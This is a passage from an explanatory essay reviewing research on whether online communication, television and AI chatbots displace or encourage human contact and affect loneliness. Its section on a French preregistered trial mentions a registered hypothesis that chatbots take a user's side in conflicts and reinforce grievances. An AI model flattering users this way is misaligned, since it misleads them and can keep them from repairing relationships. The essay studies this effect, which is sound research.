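Some studies also support social compensation, especially those that separate contact with friends from other uses. Kraut and Burke cite a one-year study of Dutch adolescents in which depression declined among those who chatted online with friends and rose among those who surfed the Web. Both patterns occurred only in adolescents who got little support from their closest friends. In the American survey of 922 people, contact with friends and family was associated with declining depression whether or not people had started with many social resources. Among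 those who used the Internet to talk to strangers, depression rose more in people who had started with the most social resources than in others.

The two hypotheses may both be right about different uses of the Internet. Extraverts gained more from the Internet as a whole in 1998, perhaps because they used it more to keep up with people. When researchers look only at contact with friends and family, people who start with less seem to gain at least as much. People with no friends or family to contact can't benefit in this way.

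### What close friends write

Facebook later let researchers record who was communicating with whom, instead of relying on people's memories. *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well‐Being depends on Communication Type* (Burke and Kraut, 2016) studied 1,910 users. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Burke and Kraut surveyed participants from 91 countries monthly for three months and matched the answers to counts of what each person had done on the site.

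People's well-being improved when they received more comments and messages that close friends had written for them. Likes, which take less effort, did not have the same benefit, and neither did reading updates that friends posted for everyone. Messages from acquaintances did not help either. Apparently it mattered both who was writing and whether they had made the effort to write.

The researchers' two descriptions of the size of the benefit seem to conflict. In their 2015 review, Kraut and Burke call the effects large compared with those of major life events. Receiving about 60 more comments from close friends was associated with as big a rise in perceived social support as follows a death in the family, when friends and relatives offer help. But Facebook's *Online or offline connecting with close friends improves well being* (2016), a summary of the same research, calls the effects "all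 pretty small". Both descriptions can be true, because well-being changes little from month to month and even a wedding may not change a questionnaire score much. Burke was a researcher at Facebook, which had an obvious interest in the findings.

An earlier study by Burke and Kraut (2014), *Growing Closer on Facebook*, measured friendships rather than feelings. It asked 3,649 users about their relationships with 26,134 friends and compared the answers over time with records of activity on the site. People who communicated more on Facebook grew closer, even after the researchers accounted for their contact in person, by phone and by email. This result is closer to what the stimulation hypothesis claims than a finding about feelings would be, since someone can feel better without their friendships improving.

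### Reconnecting and withdrawing

Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo (2018), in *Loneliness and Social Internet Use*, argue that displacement and stimulation both happen, depending on why a person goes online. They say the Internet reduces loneliness when people use it as a "way-station" to improving existing relationships or forming new ones, but deepens it when they use it to escape the discomfort of being with others.

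Loneliness also affects whether people use the Internet to add to their offline relationships or to replace them. Lonely people are more alert to signs of rejection and tend to withdraw from company. They often prefer to talk online, where they feel more in control and more able to be themselves. They are also more likely to read what others post without joining in, and less likely to meet their online friends in person. They could use the Internet to avoid people who might help, become lonelier, and then find those people even harder to face. Nowland and colleagues therefore suggest that people who have been lonely for a while may need support to change how they use the Internet.

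The theory could explain almost any result. If a man joins an online chess club, a researcher could decide afterward that he was reconnecting if he became less lonely, or withdrawing if he became lonelier. To avoid this circularity, the researcher has to find out the man's motive before seeing the outcome. Nowland and colleagues cite one study that measured motives. People who used Facebook to make new friends became less lonely over time, while those who used it to make up for poor social skills became lonelier. That supports the theory, though the second group may have been more likely to become lonelier even without Facebook.

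Age also matters. Among older adults, learning to use email or video calls has reduced loneliness, and in some studies the improvement lasted up to three years. Nowland and colleagues suggest that loneliness in old age more often comes from having few people around, which a video call can partly remedy. A student who feels lonely in a crowded hall of residence already has people nearby. Nowland and colleagues also report that friendships begun online can become as good as others once the friends meet in person, while those that stay online tend to be less close. They conclude that the benefits depend on the online and offline worlds overlapping.

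### Does the online talk cause the friendship?

Sociable people may message more and spend more time with friends because they have more friends, even if messaging has no effect on meeting. This could explain all of the main Dutch result, a correlation of 0.16 between messaging and time with friends. If sociability correlated at 0.4 with each of them, it would produce that correlation by itself (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Valkenburg and Peter acknowledged in both of their 2007 papers that surveys taken at one moment could not rule out this kind of explanation.

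Valkenburg and Peter summarise a one-year study in which adolescents who disclosed more online went on to have better friendships. Once the researchers took disclosure into account, the amount of online communication no longer predicted friendship quality, as expected if disclosure is the reason online communication helps. Valkenburg and Peter acknowledge that there was only circumstantial evidence that disclosure improves well-being through friendship.

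The Facebook studies also tested whether happier people attract more messages. If they did, well-being at the start should have predicted an increase in messages from close friends, and it did not. In other cases, well-being does seem to come first. Kraut and Burke cite a study in which adolescents' social competence and depression predicted how they behaved online seven years later, including how many people they were connected to.

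As with HomeNet, though, something else that changed between surveys could be responsible. Joining a rowing club, for example, may bring someone both more friends and more messages. Burke and Kraut allowed for events such as bereavement and losing a job, but a questionnaire can't cover everything that brings people together.

Evidence for stimulation from a single survey can be misleading. In an early study by Kraut and the Pew Internet and American Life Project, people who communicated more with someone over the Internet also phoned and saw that person more, as the stimulation hypothesis predicts. When the researchers analysed changes over time in the same data, that apparent evidence disappeared, and more Internet use went with fewer visits to the person. Internet use may have displaced visits, or one of the two people may have moved away, which would increase emails and reduce visits without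 either causing the other.

Randomised experiments would be more convincing, but those on giving up Facebook and other social media give the hypothesis little support. If Facebook as a whole stimulated friendships, people paid to leave it should have seen less of their friends, but in the large experiment before the 2018 American midterms they saw somewhat more of them. This doesn't directly contradict Burke and Kraut, because those who quit gave up everything on the site, not just messages from close friends. A proper test would remove only those messages for a few months and count how often the friends met, though it would be hard to find volunteers.

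Talking online with friends is therefore quite likely to do some good, because the longitudinal studies mostly agree and the proposed mechanism makes sense. The evidence that it makes people spend more time together is mixed. The main Dutch finding came from a survey taken at one moment, and two American longitudinal studies disagreed. In the one that began in 1998, heavier Internet users came to see more of their friends and family, while in the Pew data more Internet use went with fewer visits.

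### The person at the other end

Where researchers found benefits, people were using the technology to communicate with other people, usually ones they already knew. The Dutch teenagers were messaging their school friends, and the American adults were writing to friends and family. The Facebook users who felt better were receiving comments written by people close to them. When people used the Internet to read, shop or amuse themselves, researchers found no such benefit and sometimes harm.

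Talking to another person did not guarantee a benefit, since that person could be a stranger or an acquaintance. A close friend's response can matter afterwards. Valkenburg and Peter note that, face to face, disclosure often brings people closer only if the listener is responsive and supportive. They also link intimate disclosure to mutual liking, care and trust. The girl who is dreading the divorce learns how her friend reacts to bad news, the friend learns that the girl trusts her with it, and either of them can bring it up on Saturday.

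Nowland and colleagues report an apparent exception, in which people who posted status updates on Facebook felt less lonely over a week whether or not anyone responded. They may have felt better for having said something, or because they believed their friends were reading. But the audience was still human, and a friend who read an update could mention it later in person. Posting updates was also associated with feeling less close to individual friends over three months, so feeling less lonely for a week did not necessarily mean that the friendships were improving.

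None of these studies compared talking to a person with talking to a machine. Researchers studying online friendship had little reason to do so at the time, because almost everyone their participants talked to online was human.

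## What the two hypotheses predict when the partner is a chatbot

When the girl who dreads her parents' divorce messages her friend about it, sending the message is itself contact between them. If she types the same words to a chatbot, she may feel just as relieved, but nobody she knows finds out that she is afraid.

Unlike talking to people online, talking to a chatbot is not itself human contact, so the stimulation hypothesis can hold only if chatbots lead users to seek more human contact afterwards. The displacement hypothesis applies as before, since an evening with a chatbot takes up as much time as an evening on Facebook. Stimulation is therefore harder to support for chatbots than it was for social media, though the indirect effects could still be large.

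### How a chatbot could add contact

The woman whose friend has stopped replying could rehearse an apology with the chatbot playing the friend, and she might discover that her opening sentence sounds like an accusation. Fiction offers a rough precedent. *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016) reviews research suggesting that stories help people simulate social life and learn its rules. Much of the evidence is correlational, though, and people who are good with others may just enjoy novels more. Rehearsal could also mislead her if the chatbot forgives her at once and the friend does not.

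She could calm down by typing to a chatbot for half an hour at one in the morning, instead of sending the friend something she might regret. She may then be able to ring the friend at lunchtime without restarting the quarrel.

Confidence would take longer to build. A shy man who has had many pleasant conversations with a chatbot may start to expect people to enjoy talking to him, and so accept an invitation. Or he may expect conversations to go well only with chatbots.

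Finally, the chatbot could steer the user most directly by suggesting that they see someone. This increases human contact only if the user follows the suggestion and would not have seen that person anyway.

Each of these routes depends on the user taking a further step. If the woman uses the chatbot to rehearse a call but never makes the call, she has only spent more time with the chatbot.

### How a chatbot could reduce contact

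The simplest loss is time, and what the user gives up depends on what the chatbot replaces. A conversation at one in the morning probably replaces sleep, while one at seven in the evening might replace dinner with a flatmate.

A chatbot could also satisfy, for the moment, the need that would have sent someone to a friend. This is the displaced function described earlier, and it can happen only if the desire for company works somewhat like hunger. *Satiated With Belongingness?* (DeWall, Baumeister and Vohs, 2008) found in seven experiments that it does. In the first, the researchers gave participants false personality test results that predicted either a life full of warm relationships or a lonely one. Participants then played Operation, a game in which players need a steady hand to remove organs from a toy patient. The researchers told some participants that the game measured traits that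 are good for relationships.

Across the experiments, people who had just received a message of acceptance did relatively badly on tasks that supposedly measured social skill. Offering them cash removed the deficit, so they could do well but had less reason to try. People who expected to be alone generally did badly, but not when the task seemed to show how well they got along with others.

These experiments measured effort at laboratory tasks, which are very different from ringing a friend. The loss of drive was also temporary, so if the woman doesn't ring tonight because the chatbot made her feel better, she may still ring tomorrow.

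The same comfort could lead to more contact or less. Gabriel and colleagues cite evidence that people who have just been rejected pay closer attention to social cues, agree more readily with others and become keener to meet people, so the discomfort helps to repair relationships. If discomfort would make the woman call, relieving it removes her reason to do so, but if she wants to call and is too angry or frightened, relieving it makes the call possible. Comfort should therefore do the most good for people who are avoiding a conversation and the most harm to people who were about to have one.

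Some losses would have nothing to do with comfort. A junior accountant who asks a chatbot how to record a lease, instead of asking the colleague who knows, loses five minutes of conversation and the chance that it leads to lunch. Neither of them would think of this as emotional use of AI. But without the chatbot, she might not have asked anyone. *Digital Companionship* found that some users valued ChatGPT as a place to be open about difficulties at work that might have strained their relationships with people.

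A growing preference for chatbots as the easier listeners would be the most lasting loss. Participants in *Digital Companionship* praised chatbots for their patience and lack of judgement, and one deleted all mention of a conversation from her chatbot's memory, which she could not have done with a friend. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that people who get used to simulated empathy may come to find real empathy inadequate. Such a user would choose the chatbot even when a friend was available. The paper treats this shift as inevitable, which is too strong, because someone could equally tire of a listener that never disagrees or has a bad day, and value friends more.

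### Adding up the routes

The balance is a simple sum:

net change in contact = (rehearsal + calming + confidence + suggestion) − (time + satisfied need + redirected questions + preference)

Each term is the amount of human contact a person gains or loses through that route, compared with having no chatbot. The displacement hypothesis predicts a negative total, and the stimulation hypothesis predicts a positive one.

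Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for 30 minutes a day, or 210 minutes a week. All the numbers below are invented.

| Route | What changes | Minutes of contact per week |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Every four weeks, he has a 40-minute talk with his father that he would have avoided | +10 |
| Calming | Every two weeks, he makes a 20-minute call that he would have been too angry to make | +10 |
| Confidence | Every four weeks, he stays for an hour's drink after football | +15 |
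| Suggestion | Every four weeks, he follows a suggestion to see a friend, for 80 minutes | +20 |
| Time | He loses 0.1 minutes of contact for each minute with the chatbot | −21 |
| Satisfied need | He makes one fewer 20-minute call to his sister each week | −20 |
| Redirected questions | He asks colleagues three fewer five-minute questions each week | −15 |
| Preference | Every four weeks, he skips an hour's lunch with a friend | −15 |
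| **Total** | | **−16** |

He gains 55 minutes a week with people and loses 71, so the displacement effect is larger by 16 minutes. But this result is sensitive to the assumptions. If he followed a suggestion every week instead of every four weeks, he would gain 115 minutes and end up 44 ahead. If each minute with the chatbot displaced 0.4 minutes with people, the rate Nie's survey implied for the Internet and family time, he would lose 134 minutes and end up 79 behind.

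Each lost minute should be counted only once. It belongs under time if the man doesn't ring his sister because he has no time left that evening, and under satisfied need if he has a free hour but no longer feels like talking.

The total also leaves out quality, which the stimulation hypothesis includes. A short, calm call may do more for him than a long one made in a rage. A small net change would also hide the fact that he has replaced calls to his sister with talks with his father.

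Heavier use probably makes the balance of benefit and harm worse. Every extra hour with the chatbot takes time from something else, whereas one rehearsal may be enough to prepare for a difficult conversation. The balance should also differ between people. Someone who hardly sees anyone has little contact to lose, so they may benefit overall, as the social compensation hypothesis would predict, provided that the chatbot's encouragement leads them to see other people.

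### Social media and television as precedents

Experiments on social media suggest a modest loss for the time term, which is a reasonable guide to what chatbots would do. We can infer little about the other terms from social media, because its benefits came from messages between people and most of the time spent on it did little to satisfy the need for a sympathetic listener.

Television is closer to a chatbot in one respect, because there is no person at the other end. *IT Use and Social/Media Time Displacement* describes a 1972 analysis by Robinson of people in 12 countries. Television owners watched for nearly ten hours a week but spent only two and a half hours less than non-owners on radio, films and light fiction. They also spent less time on social activities outside the home, though more contact at home partly offset this. The owners may have differed from non-owners in other ways,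 such as having more money or small children.

*Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) provides a better test. It compared more than 600 villages in Java, Indonesia, where mountains blocked some television signals but not others. The villages had looked much alike before private television arrived. For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, the village had about 7% fewer social groups, and the typical adult took part in about 4% fewer types of social activity over three months. People did not make up the difference with informal gatherings.

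Olken compared whole villages, whereas the Facebook experiments removed one person at a time. His results therefore include what happens when the neighbours are also at home watching television. The effect of chatbots might likewise be larger once a person's friends use them too, since fewer people would be looking for someone to talk to.

People with better reception also reported less trust in others, and Olken suggests that lost time may not fully explain this. The content of the programmes could also have mattered.

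In the late 1980s, some West Germans could receive commercial television channels by aerial and others could not, depending on which transmitters had spare frequencies. Chadi and Hoffmann (2026), in *Television, health, and happiness*, found that people who gained access watched more television, spent less time on housework, and became more satisfied with their lives, with no harm to their health. Heavy viewers looked worse off in ordinary survey comparisons, but probably because unhappy or unhealthy people watch more.

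This doesn't contradict the Javanese result, because people can enjoy their evenings more while going to fewer meetings. But it is a reason not to assume that a substitute for company makes people feel worse, or that people who feel better are seeing more of their friends.

### A snack for the need to belong

Research on one-sided attachments deals more directly with whether something other than a person can satisfy a social need. Psychologists call it parasocial interaction when viewers respond to a presenter or character as if the two were together. Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that the interaction is one-sided because the viewer's reactions never reach the person on the screen.

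Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people engage in "social snacking", using reminders or substitutes to tide themselves over when they lack company. *Chicken soup really is good for the soul* (Troisi and Gabriel, 2011) gives photographs and letters from loved ones as examples. Under the related social surrogacy hypothesis, a favourite television programme can itself provide a feeling of belonging.

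*Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009) tested it in four studies. People said they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In one experiment, participants first wrote about a conflict with someone close to them. Those who then wrote about whatever happened to be on television had lower self-esteem, worse moods and stronger feelings of rejection, while those who wrote about a favourite programme did not.

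So a substitute can ease the pain of a quarrel. The closest evidence on whether it also makes people less likely to reconcile comes from two other sets of experiments.

In *Products as Pals*, Mourey, Olson and Yoon (2017) made people feel left out, then had them interact with either ordinary products or products that seemed alive in some way. Afterwards, the second group expected to need less contact with those close to them than the first group did. The effect was weaker when the researchers pointed out that the product wasn't alive.

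In *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018) had 79 people interact with an animated character. The character responded to some of them with sociable body language. Among people with a strong need to belong, those who met the responsive character were less willing to take part in social activities afterwards. The study found no such effect among people with a weaker need to belong.

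Both findings fit a temporarily satisfied need, but they are about what people said they wanted to do, not what they did over the following week. The second is also statistically weak. With 79 people split into two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if that difference is about 0.63 SD or more, and detecting whether an effect varies between kinds of people usually takes a much larger sample.

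Gabriel and colleagues think that substitutes mostly supplement real relationships, and they have grown uneasy with the word "surrogate". They point out that people with strong parasocial attachments tend to be more extraverted and empathetic, and that chronic loneliness does not predict such attachments. This is good evidence against the stereotype that fans are friendless, but weaker evidence against displacement, since a sociable person could still see her friends a little less because of a television series.

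They also describe two studies of trauma suggesting that surrogates may not help the people most drawn to them. The more symptoms of post-traumatic stress people had, the more they turned to surrogates when lonely. But participants with the disorder felt worse after thinking about a surrogate, while those who had been through trauma without developing the disorder felt more connected.

### What a chatbot does differently

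*When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray et al., 2025) defines symbolic bonds as one-sided ties to targets that don't interact, such as celebrities and fictional characters. Chatbots reply, so they don't fit that definition. If responsiveness mattered in Krämer's experiment, a chatbot that replies to what someone has just written should satisfy the need for company more fully than a television programme does. But its replies also let people rehearse conversations, such as an apology, which they can't do with a television character.

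Many chatbots also remember past conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, found that memory helped users see the companion as the same entity from day to day, and made interruptions and memory lapses upsetting. Memory could strengthen a user's preference for the chatbot, because she does not have to explain her family again. It would also let the chatbot follow up on her human relationships, for example by asking whether she called a friend they had discussed.

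A chatbot has no needs of its own. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, quotes a researcher named Li, who points out that people can get a lot from a chatbot but never have the chance "to give something back". If people need to feel useful to someone, a chatbot would probably leave that need unmet, so they would still have a reason to see friends.

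The largest difference is that a chatbot can recommend human contact and fit the recommendation to the person. A television series can't detect that a viewer is on her fourth episode because she quarrelled with a friend, or suggest that she ring the friend. None of the older research can show how large the suggestion term is, and in the worked example that term alone could reverse the result.

### Predictions registered in advance

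Three economists in France published their predictions before starting their trial, which left them less room to choose an explanation afterwards. The plan in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is dated 3 January, and the trial's registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists the intervention as starting on 26 January.

They planned to recruit 10,000 adults and ask a randomly chosen half to have at least one short conversation a day with an AI tool about personal matters, for 28 days. The other half would carry on as usual. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the trial would still have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

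The plan includes two competing hypotheses about feelings, support and rumination. Under the support hypothesis, talking to AI helps people put their worries into words and think them through, so they should become less lonely and more satisfied with their lives. Under the rumination hypothesis, it keeps their attention on their problems, so they should become lonelier and more depressed, or at least not improve. They might still ask for more money to give up the AI for a week, because people can value something that does them no good.

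The plan includes two competing hypotheses about contact with others. If AI complements human contact by helping people cope, they should eat fewer lunches and dinners alone, meet friends and relatives more often, and be happier with those relationships. If AI substitutes for human contact by becoming a convenient alternative, the opposite should happen on each measure.

The plan's main strength is that the two pairs are separate. Support and substitution could occur together, so that people felt better while seeing less of their friends.

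Fréget and colleagues also registered a hypothesis that would add another loss to the sum above. When people describe a conflict to an AI, it may take their side and reinforce the grievance, making them less likely to repair the relationship. They expected this mainly among participants who thought the AI was biased towards their own view. Fréget later told Fortune (2026) that such a conversation could make someone a little less likely to ring a friend or go out for a meal.

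The plan is a limited test of the separate routes. It would record the lunch that the man in the example skips, but not the call he doesn't make to his sister or the questions he no longer asks at work. People could eat alone more often because chatbot use takes up their time, satisfies their need for company or changes their preferences. Fréget, Reshef and Senik eventually report in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* that loneliness and isolation both rose, but this finding cannot show which of these explanations is responsible.

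### What would refute each prediction

To test a single route, a study has to change only that route, for example by giving two groups the same chatbot but having it suggest human contact to only one of them. Finding no difference refutes a predicted effect only if the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters and long enough for it to appear.

| Claim or route | Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
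|---|---|---|
| Displacement overall | People given a chatbot have less human contact than people without one | They have as much or more |
| Stimulation overall | People given a chatbot have more or better human contact | The amount and quality stay the same or fall |
| Time | More minutes with a chatbot mean less contact, even when the topic is trivia | Extra minutes on trivia cost no contact |
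| Satisfied need | Lonely users contact fewer people in the day after a comforting conversation | They contact as many as after a neutral conversation |
| Redirected questions | Staff given an assistant ask colleagues fewer questions | They ask as many as staff without one |
| Preference | Over months, users increasingly choose the chatbot when a friend is also available | They choose it no more often than at the start |
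| Reinforced grievance | Users repair fewer quarrels when the chatbot takes their side | They repair as many as users of an impartial chatbot |
| Rehearsal, calming and confidence | Users who talk to a chatbot before a conversation they dread are more likely to go through with it | They are no more likely to than people who prepare alone |
| Suggestion | Users see more people when the chatbot suggests it | They see no more people than users of the same chatbot without suggestions |

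## Comfort in the moment and loneliness over months

Suppose the woman whose friend has stopped replying talks to a chatbot for half an hour and goes to sleep feeling less alone. A researcher who asked about her loneliness right after the conversation would record an improvement, but one who asked three months later, with the friends still not speaking, might find her lonelier than before. Both results could be accurate, because loneliness can be a feeling that passes in an hour or a condition that lasts for years.

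Much of the disagreement between studies of chatbots and loneliness comes from measuring loneliness at different times. People usually feel less lonely right after a friendly conversation with a chatbot. Over weeks or months, most studies find either no improvement or a slight rise in loneliness, although a few find a lasting benefit.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on short-term relief. In April 2023, participants spent 15 minutes on one of several activities and rated their loneliness out of 100 just before and just after. One activity was talking to Jessie, an early chatbot that ran on a variant of GPT-3. Some people knew Jessie was a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to a person.

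| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with the chatbot, believing it was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |

The chatbot clearly did better than sitting alone, which made people lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it did better than YouTube, but this is much less certain. Loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group and not quite significantly in the YouTube group, which doesn't establish that the two drops differed. The published figures imply a difference of 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The finding that a chatbot works as well as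 a person is similarly imprecise, and the person was another paid stranger, not a friend.

A later experiment with 1,381 people gives a better idea of what made the difference. De Freitas and colleagues built three chatbots on GPT-4 with different instructions. The first, Jessie, was caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant that could help with any topic but stayed formal and did not respond emotionally. The third could only do grammar, simple arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and hardly changed with the third.

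Participants also rated how heard they felt, for example whether the chatbot had put itself in their shoes. Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard statistically accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as how competent the chatbot seemed. This doesn't prove that feeling heard caused the relief. People gave both ratings after the conversation, and someone who had cheered up for another reason might have rated everything about Jessie more generously. The formal assistant is also a poor stand-in for ChatGPT or Claude, which respond to people's feelings.

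Asking people about loneliness before a conversation might prompt them to report an improvement after it. To check this, the researchers measured loneliness in another 713 people only after the conversation. Those who had talked to Jessie averaged 26 for loneliness, and those who had talked to the limited chatbot averaged 37. So the relief is probably real, and people can feel it without believing that anyone is there.

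### The relief wears off

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in April 2024, using GPT-4 and giving Jessie a memory of earlier conversations. Of those who finished, 314 talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only answered the questions about loneliness. Over the week, the first group's loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before their conversations and 30.7 after.

People's loneliness scores fell by about one point a day over the week, so most of the six-point relief from each session had gone by the next one. If it had lasted, their scores would have fallen by about 40 points, which is more than their starting scores. The control group's loneliness fell by 1.4 points a day without any chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may themselves have felt caring.

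They write that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", which is true of the individual sessions. But the comparison with the control group used scores from just after a conversation, so it can't show that a week of conversations left people less lonely between sessions.

Temporary relief can still be worth having. People take painkillers for it, and someone awake at one in the morning may only want to feel better until breakfast. The relief becomes a problem if it lets them put off something that would have helped for longer.

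### Two weeks of texting a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia measured short-term mood and lasting loneliness in the same people. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

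The students filled in the UCLA loneliness scale before the study and again on day 15. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% among both those who texted Sam and those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC reports that the students who texted Sam were still in a less negative mood afterwards than the journal group, so a researcher who measured only mood would have concluded that Sam worked.

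Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students paired with a person exchanged contact details afterwards, while very few kept talking to Sam.

Li attributes the difference to reciprocity, the chance to give support as well as receive it. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' messages did, so the students who texted Sam did receive sympathy. But they expressed far less empathy towards Sam than the other students expressed towards each other.

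The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways. A student can invite someone to a study group. The pairs also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them trust each other. The psychologist Nicholas Epley gave Fortune a different explanation, that a chatbot can't give people the sense of being known by another person. Researchers could isolate reciprocity by pairing some students with people who listen but never mention their own troubles. If reciprocity matters, those students should benefit less than students whose partners also confide in them.

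It would be unwise to have chatbots pretend to need looking after. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which some Replika users came to see their companion as a conscious partner with emotional needs and felt obliged to meet them. Someone could spend many evenings trying to meet those needs without benefiting anyone.

With about 100 students in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 SD, so Sam could still have had a small effect in either direction. The researchers say they did not find chatbots harmful. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and Dunn points out that students on a campus have many people to meet, unlike an elderly person living alone.

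### Three weeks of Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion for slightly longer. They randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their friendships, family and community. Like the experiment with Sam, this trial could have missed a small change.

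The Replika users did report wanting company more than the people playing word games. After one week they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third. If a chatbot satisfied the need for company, the Replika group should have scored lower. But the questions asked whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and they could have wanted these from Replika. The difference may also be due to chance, since the study measured several outcomes several times.

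Guingrich and Graziano were particularly interested in whether people saw the chatbot as humanlike, for example as conscious or able to feel love. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but those who were lonelier at the start did not. People who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52).

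The researchers describe this as a possible cause for concern, but the effects people reported were mostly good. The more humanlike people found Replika, the more they believed it had helped their dealings with others (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71). Their social health scores showed no such pattern. Either the scale missed a real improvement, or people who had grown fond of Replika gave it credit for things it hadn't done.

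Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. This is some evidence that companion chatbots don't hook everyone who tries them. But these people tried Replika because researchers paid them, and people who seek out a companion themselves may find it much harder to give up.

### A year of surveys

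Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn studied people who chose how much to use chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Every four months, they asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported social use in each survey, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026).

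People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

A statistical model can separate the two directions because the surveys come in order. In its simplest form, a model of this kind has two equations:

isolation now = a × isolation four months ago + b × chatbot use four months ago

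chatbot use now = c × chatbot use four months ago + d × isolation four months ago

If isolation leads people to use chatbots but using them doesn't affect isolation, d should be positive and b about zero. If using chatbots isolates people but isolation doesn't affect who uses them, b should be positive and d about zero. Folk and Dunn's result corresponds to positive values for both.

Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, so two people who gave the same answer may not have been equally isolated. One may have been lonelier but answered on a good day. Lonelier people use chatbots more, so this would be more common among chatbot users than among others with the same answer. When asked again months later, these users would tend to report their usual, higher level of isolation, and the chatbot would appear to have isolated them even if it had no effect.

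Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of social connection, which should be less affected by this problem. People who felt less connected on that measure still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says this is because the broader measure reflects a stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months with a chatbot wouldn't be expected to change. That may be right, but the pattern would look much the same if noise in a single question had produced the apparent harm.

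Events between surveys could also explain the result, as in the earlier longitudinal studies. Folk and Dunn accounted for moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent, but they could hardly account for every event, such as a quarrel with a friend. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and Folk warned against calling the result a "spiral".

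Evidence from Reddit is similarly mixed. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched users of AI companions with similar people and compared how the language of the two groups changed. The companion users came to write more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can't account for a crisis that someone hasn't written about, and that crisis might be why they turned to an AI companion.

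Another recent study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, suggests that support from a chatbot can reduce loneliness in one way while increasing it in another. The study surveyed students three times, and those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. Students with good support in real life had more of the benefit and less of the harm, as the rich-get-richer hypothesis predicts.

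### People with few close ties

The social compensation hypothesis predicts that people with few social ties gain most from chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a study of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They asked participants about their well-being, their chatbot use and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters. They also collected chat histories from 237 of the participants, about 465,000 messages in total.

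Only 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking users only for their main reason would therefore miss most companionship use.

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being however the researchers measured companionship. Among people who named it as their main purpose, the association was stronger for those who used the chatbots heavily or told them more about themselves. Neither of these differences was significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

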